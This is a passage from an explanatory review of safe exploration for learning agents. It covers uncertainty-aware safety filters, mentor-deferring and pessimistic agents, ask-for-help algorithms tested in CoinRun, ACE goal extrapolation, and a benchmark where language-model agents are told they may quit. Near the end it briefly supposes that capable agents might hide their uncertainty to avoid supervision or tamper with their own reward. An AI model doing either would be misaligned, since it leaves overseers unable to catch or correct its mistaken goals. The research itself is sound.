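A model's predictions can be badly wrong for situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. For one region, the training images never showed the car entering it. When the model predicted a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A safety filter trained on these predictions would treat driving into the region as harmless.

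Seo and colleagues respond by measuring the model's uncertainty as the disagreement between several networks that predict the next state. The filter treats a step as a failure if the model predicts a known failure or if this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter steered the robot back towards familiar states, which prevented failures that the recordings had not covered.

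For an agent with a proxy goal, the remedy has the same drawback as pessimistic learning. The agent may avoid the unfamiliar ledge in reality because the model is uncertain about it, and the model then stays uncertain because the agent never goes there. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, also concludes that the model's accuracy and data coverage still limit imagined paths.

Some recent work tries to make such filters less cautious. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and adjusts its caution to the size of the error. This could open up regions that the model predicts well, but only once the robot has come close enough to make the comparison. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines a different cause of caution. A model compresses each camera image into a short code, and if a safe state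 and an unsafe one receive the same code, a filter that blocks the unsafe state must also block the safe one. For example, if a coin on a solid ledge and a coin on a crumbling one shared a code, a cautious filter would keep the agent from both. Of the three designs compared, the one with a separate network for encoding safety blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

Rahtz and colleagues found evidence that safe recordings are sometimes enough. They removed every recording in which a contractor fell, then retrained the models and collected new ratings. The final agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had rated clips as bad when the agent only came close to the edge, so the agent could learn to keep away from it without any prediction of a fall.

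This works for teaching avoidance, but detecting a proxy goal may require knowing what lies beyond the edge. If the only displaced coins were on a platform across a gap, safe recordings would show people staying back from the gap. The agent would learn to stay back too, and it would never train on a clip of anyone reaching a coin. Rahtz and colleagues also note that some hazards have no visible margin. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

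Designers can break the circle with knowledge from elsewhere. They can write the relevant physics into a simulator, add recordings of past accidents, or stage a harmless version of the danger, such as dropping plastic cups. A video model such as Veo has also learned from a vast number of internet videos, which may show hazards that the designers' own robots have never encountered. The team successfully replicated the scenes with the hand and the scissors, which suggests that this can work. But they replicated scenes in which the simulator had predicted trouble, so the result does not show how often the simulator misses a danger.

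The model does not have to be accurate in every respect. Kazantzidis and colleagues reduced their recordings from 600 to 25, after which the model could barely reproduce a bend in the road, yet the agent still drove fairly well. With 10 recordings, the agent could hardly drive. To correct a goal, the model mainly has to be accurate about the action that reveals it. In the coin example, it has to show correctly whether the agent can reach the displaced coin and what touching it looks like.

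### A correct reward in the imagined situation

The agent needs the right reward in the hazardous region as well as an accurate model of it. Güzel and colleagues train a reward-predicting network on the same recordings as the rest of the model. If those recordings came from CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, the network could learn to predict reward for reaching the wall. An agent that practised inside this model would collect imagined reward for running past coins placed elsewhere to reach the wall, and more practice would strengthen this proxy goal.

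A person who rates imagined clips can prevent this, since they know that the coin matters even if no recording shows a displaced one. But their ratings have to be accurate in the cases that count. Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately falsified some of the answers given to their method. It performed only modestly worse when 60% of the answers about pairs of harmless clips were wrong, but broke down once more than about 15% of the answers about clips with unsafe driving were wrong.

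A reward model can also learn a proxy from correct ratings. The DROPJ agent drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with staying on the road and green with leaving it. The clips contained no green roads or grey grass, which could have taught the model not to rely on colour. Designers who use imagined situations therefore have to vary them as widely as they would vary real ones.

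People also have to recognise what they are judging. Rahtz and colleagues consider this realistic for current tasks but warn that future systems might interfere with their own reward in ways that nobody notices. The researchers' models were also not accurate enough to certify an agent before deployment. A person could explore them with a keyboard and see, for example, what happened when the agent walked backwards off the edge. This can expose an absurd prediction, but detecting one that is plausible but wrong would take evidence from the real environment.

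## Asking for help instead of taking the risk

When designers cannot trust a simulator or a learned model to show what a dangerous action leads to, someone has to find out in the real environment. The agent can leave this to a mentor, who acts in its place or shows it what to do. One argument for using a mentor is a proof that an agent that explores thoroughly enough on its own will eventually come to harm.

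### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that must do well in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The environment never restarts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

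V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1,

where h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, V(h) is the discounted reward it can expect from there (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect. The comparison starts from the agent's present position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no other policy would do better inside the trap.

An agent with this guarantee could not forever keep a proxy goal that reduced its reward. If valuable coins kept appearing off its route and within reach, it would eventually learn to collect them. But Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent also tries everything else it can. With probability 1, any given event either happens at some point or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the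 agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself even on purpose. That inability would not matter for a chess program, but an autopilot that could not crash the plane by any sequence of actions would have little control over the plane.

The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. The proof has four steps:

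1. Take any plan and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose that the agent carries out the plan in this situation only seven times and then never again.
2. Some other environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two.
3. In that other environment, the agent would miss the maximum reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must make the eighth attempt, and by the same argument every later one.
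4. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this is 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it keeps falling towards 0.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

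The result is less alarming for agents whose designers can rule out most environments in advance, because such an agent does not have to test every far-fetched possibility. An agent can also give up the guarantee and weigh what it might gain from each experiment against what it might lose. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 at first but may switch to 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks it 50% likely that the second action will never give a reward. One early attempt is worthwhile, but if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, that probability rises to about 99%, and from then on it expects more reward from never trying again. This agent stays safe, but if the second action does start to give a reward later, the agent will not find out.

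### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues therefore designed an agent, called Mentee, that never explores by itself. It keeps two sets of beliefs, one about how the environment works and one about how its mentor behaves. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · IG(m, k)},

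where IG(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps, and η is a constant. The sum runs over all lengths m, and over k from 0 to m − 1, so the agent also considers long demonstrations whose value shows only at the end. The more it expects to learn, the more often it defers.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring falls to 0 and that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor. The agent defers less over time because its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much information it can gain over its lifetime, so it can't keep expecting to learn a fixed amount from the mentor. Once it has little left to learn, it can predict accurately how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. If its own policy earned less, it would switch to the mentor's.

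Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, squares that often gave a reward of 1, and traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than either its mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

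Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still take a disastrous action that it has wrongly judged harmless.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining danger with an agent that is pessimistic whenever it acts alone. At each step:

1. It ranks its models of the world by how probable its experience makes them, and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%.
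2. It finds the policy that does best in the worst of these models, maximising over π [min over ν of V(π, ν)], where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in model ν.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also does so if its own worst-case value is 0.

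A pessimistic agent that learns offline never learns what its dataset lacks, but this agent can ask its mentor for the missing evidence. Cohen and Hutter prove that it, too, gets at least as much reward as its mentor in the limit, while the probability that it asks falls to 0.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For a given event, this holds throughout the agent's lifetime with a probability of at least

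1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to one particular model. This model matches the real world exactly until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the event has not happened, the model fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does, so no observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the model stays among those that the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If w is 0.001, for example, the agent needs β at 0.99999 for a probability of at least 99%.

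The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the agent's class of models is rich enough to represent it. But the theorem applies to good surprises as well as bad ones. Touching a displaced CoinRun coin for the first time is also an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not do it before its mentor did. Once the mentor has touched one, the reward refutes the model that predicted only zeros, and the agent can start to consider touching such coins itself.

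The mentor doesn't have to act perfectly. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to call heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up calling heads more than half the time. It improves on the mentor by more often choosing the better of the actions the mentor already takes. So a CoinRun mentor who only occasionally took the detour to a displaced coin might be enough.

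In both papers, the agent is guaranteed to eventually get at least as much reward as its mentor. In CoinRun, an agent that only runs right gets less reward than a mentor who collects every coin, so it falls short of the guarantee. If the mentor also only runs right, the agent already matches its reward and may keep its proxy goal. Both agents are also idealised. Cohen and Hutter concede that theirs is practical only with a very simple class of models, and neither guarantee limits how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

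### Asking less and less often

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain such time limits in a simpler setting. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff μ of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is

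(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

The agent never sees a payoff, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers. To apply them to new inputs it needs an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′),

where π_m is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the present situation x.

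Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose the right action for each one independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Each mistake carries an average 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its probability of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

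The positive result therefore adds a second assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting where mistakes are harmless. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of candidates that don't match the answers, which keeps the number of mistakes small. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also checks the action a candidate selects before taking it. It finds the most similar past input for which the mentor chose the same action, and if that input is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor.

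Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of rounds with a question then fall to 0. The rate depends on n, the number of dimensions that describe an input. If we ignore constants and logarithms, after T rounds the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions like T^(−1/(4n+2)). With one dimension, these are 1% and 10% after a million rounds. With ten dimensions, they are still 52% and 72%, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions unless a program first condenses it.

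Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a later result with Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell. It covers environments that never reset, where actions have lasting effects and the agent has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The rates of regret and of questions both fall to 0 there too. Plaut does not intend the algorithm for practical use, because it requires perfect measurements of how similar two situations are.

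With these algorithms, watching a mentor fetch a displaced coin can correct the agent's goal, so the agent does not need to receive reward for touching one. As with Mentee, a mentor who ran past the coin would teach the agent to do the same. The agent must also ask for help in levels where the coin has moved. It may not do so if it uses a crude measure of similarity, because moving a coin changes only a few pixels and the new level looks very much like thousands of familiar ones.

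### When no mentor is available

Without a mentor, the agent needs some other protection, because if one of two untried actions leads to lasting reward and the other to ruin, it can only guess. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume that it can always fall back on doing nothing. In each round it either commits, following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive in the most familiar situation and changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

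One proof shows that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if inputs can lie extremely far from the familiar case, because that round may bring an enormous loss. Another shows that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to 0 if every input lies far from the familiar case, because committing even once risks a huge loss and never committing may give up a reward of 1 in every round.

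Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes. It divides the possible inputs into small regions and trusts those within a certain distance of the familiar case. In a trusted region, it commits until it has enough evidence that committing does harm. Outside the trusted regions, it abstains. The trusted distance is greater when the agent has more rounds ahead. Average regret falls to 0 if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. As with the mentor algorithms, the bound is useful only when a few dimensions describe the input.

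This method can limit the harm from a wrongly learned goal, but it can't correct the goal. An agent that abstains gets no information about what it would have earned by committing, and the algorithm never changes the policy the agent commits to. If pursuing the proxy goal causes losses in slightly unfamiliar situations, the agent learns to abstain there. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns 0, the same as abstaining, so the agent would have no reason to abstain.

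### Agents that are confident where they are wrong

All of these methods depend on the agent, or a rule attached to it, recognising when to be careful. This is difficult when the agent has learned a proxy goal. The agent that runs right still has a clear aim in a level where the coin has been moved, so it may not hesitate.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and another on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a rule triggered a request for help, the second agent, acting as mentor, chose the first agent's next action.

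Five of the rules measured how unsure the agent was about its next action, for example by the probability of its most likely move. All five raised its reward, even with few requests for help, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin and the level had not ended.

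Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It did barely better than the first five rules when applied to the image on the screen. It did better when applied to the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes just before choosing an action. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked about as well as this version of the detector and significantly better than the rules based on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because many come early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

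To find out how good a rule could be, they trained two more on the test levels themselves, which designers could not normally do. Both far outperformed all the other rules, but in different ways:

| What the rule could see | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

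Under the first rule, the agent asked for help when the coin appeared. Under the second, it mostly asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This would fit Shah and colleagues' finding that making the coin invisible barely changed their agents' rewards. The evidence is indirect, since the second rule may have missed a faint trace of the coin in the features. If the conclusion is right, however, the coin's move cannot be detected from those features alone.

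Czempin, Trinh and colleagues continued this work in a 2026 paper that Plaut summarises. In their version, once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and a detector based on several networks did no better than a baseline that chooses at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the mentor. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the other, it asks with a fixed small probability at every step. The project also covers the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues, but Plaut gives results only for CoinRun.

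Plaut interprets the fixed-probability rule as a way to call the mentor when a level has gone unsolved for too long. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of calling at each step. An agent that collects the coin after 50 steps has a 22% chance of having called the mentor by then. An agent that ran past the coin and is still jumping against the wall after 1,000 steps has a 99% chance. The agent therefore calls the mentor in most of the failures, without having to test whether a situation is unfamiliar.

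Asking for help works in CoinRun because going to the wall is harmless. If the wrong goal led the agent over a cliff, it would usually ask too late. Plaut suggests testing this with a version of the game in which the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. A detector recognises erratic behaviour because the robot's planned actions keep changing from one moment to the next. If the robot acts steadily but makes no progress, a second check is needed, in which a model that understands both images and text compares video of the robot with a written description of the task. An agent with a proxy goal acts steadily, so only the second check could catch it. This check has an advantage over the agent's own uncertainty because it uses a description of what the designers want, but it can't detect a failure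 until the lack of progress is visible.

In both CoinRun studies, asking for help improved the agent's result on a level but left its policy unchanged, so it would run past the next displaced coin too unless it asked again. Plaut lists learning from the mentor's demonstrations as future work. More capable systems might hide their uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this, and proposes having the agent ask for help during training, when it starts out uncertain about its objective and so has a reason to ask.

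### Forming rival goals before asking

An agent that considers only one goal has nothing to ask about. The method of Armstrong and colleagues, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), gives the agent several candidates. It belongs to a family of methods that train a group of models to agree on the original data but to rely on different features, so that they disagree on new data. In CoinRun it worked as follows:

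1. An agent trained on ordinary levels and recorded which scenes brought reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
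4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each function and picked the one that showed the real goal.
5. The agent trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested it in the same way as their ordinary agent.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right at random | 55.50% |
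| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% |

The human feedback was one choice between two pictures, a single bit of information. Armstrong and colleagues stress that the agent used no new reward information. It received no numerical reward in the new levels, but it learned from the person's choice which goal was right, as it would have from reward for a displaced coin. The version that averaged the two functions used no human feedback and still beat the ordinary agent by about 6 percentage points.

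The agent's behaviour also improved. In a level where the ordinary agent jumped against the wall with the coin behind it, the ACE agent turned back and fetched the coin.

It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, whereas an ordinary agent, according to Plaut, misses about 5% of coins when they are at the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues do not say how much of this gap comes from the difficulty of the levels, the short retraining or errors in the chosen reward function. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily learn why it worked or whether it would work elsewhere. CoinRun suits it well because there are two obvious candidate goals and one picture is enough to tell them apart. In a more complex task, the intended goal might not be among the candidates, and a person choosing between two wrong goals could not correct the agent.

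ACE is useful for safe exploration mainly because the agent can form the second candidate by seeing a displaced coin, without touching it. A safety rule that kept the agent off a ledge above lava would not stop it from recording a coin on the ledge from below, and a person could then confirm that the coin was the goal. Rating imagined behaviour also uses human judgement, but it requires a model that can generate the dangerous scene. ACE requires real images of situations that distinguish the candidates, so it fails if the safety rule also keeps the agent from seeing them. Its last step also involves new trials, which would need their own safeguards on a real machine.

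### Telling language models that they may quit

Mentors are harder to arrange for language model agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser on a user's behalf. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues therefore tested in 2025 whether such agents would stop when a task became risky. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model scores the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut, who took part in the work, reports the results.

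Each of 12 models did every task three times. The first run used the standard instructions. Another run added a sentence allowing the model to quit whenever it wanted. The remaining run used longer instructions that required the model to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information it needed to act safely.

| Added instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
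|---|---|---|
| May quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit in the listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Proprietary models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gained the most safety, an average of 0.64, though some of them also lost more helpfulness than the open models did. The experiment does not establish that quitting caused the improvement, because the longer instructions also told the models to think about harm. A prompt that did this without mentioning quitting might have worked as well, and Plaut plans to add that comparison. All the results come from a single benchmark.

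Quitting prevents the harm that continuing might have caused, but it provides no corrective evidence. Like an agent that abstains, a model that stops before sending a risky email gets no feedback on whether sending it would have been right. Designers could still pass the tasks a model quits to a person and train the model on what the person does. This would help with tasks the model was uncertain about, but a model confidently pursuing the wrong goal would have no reason to quit, so its mistakes would not appear among those tasks.
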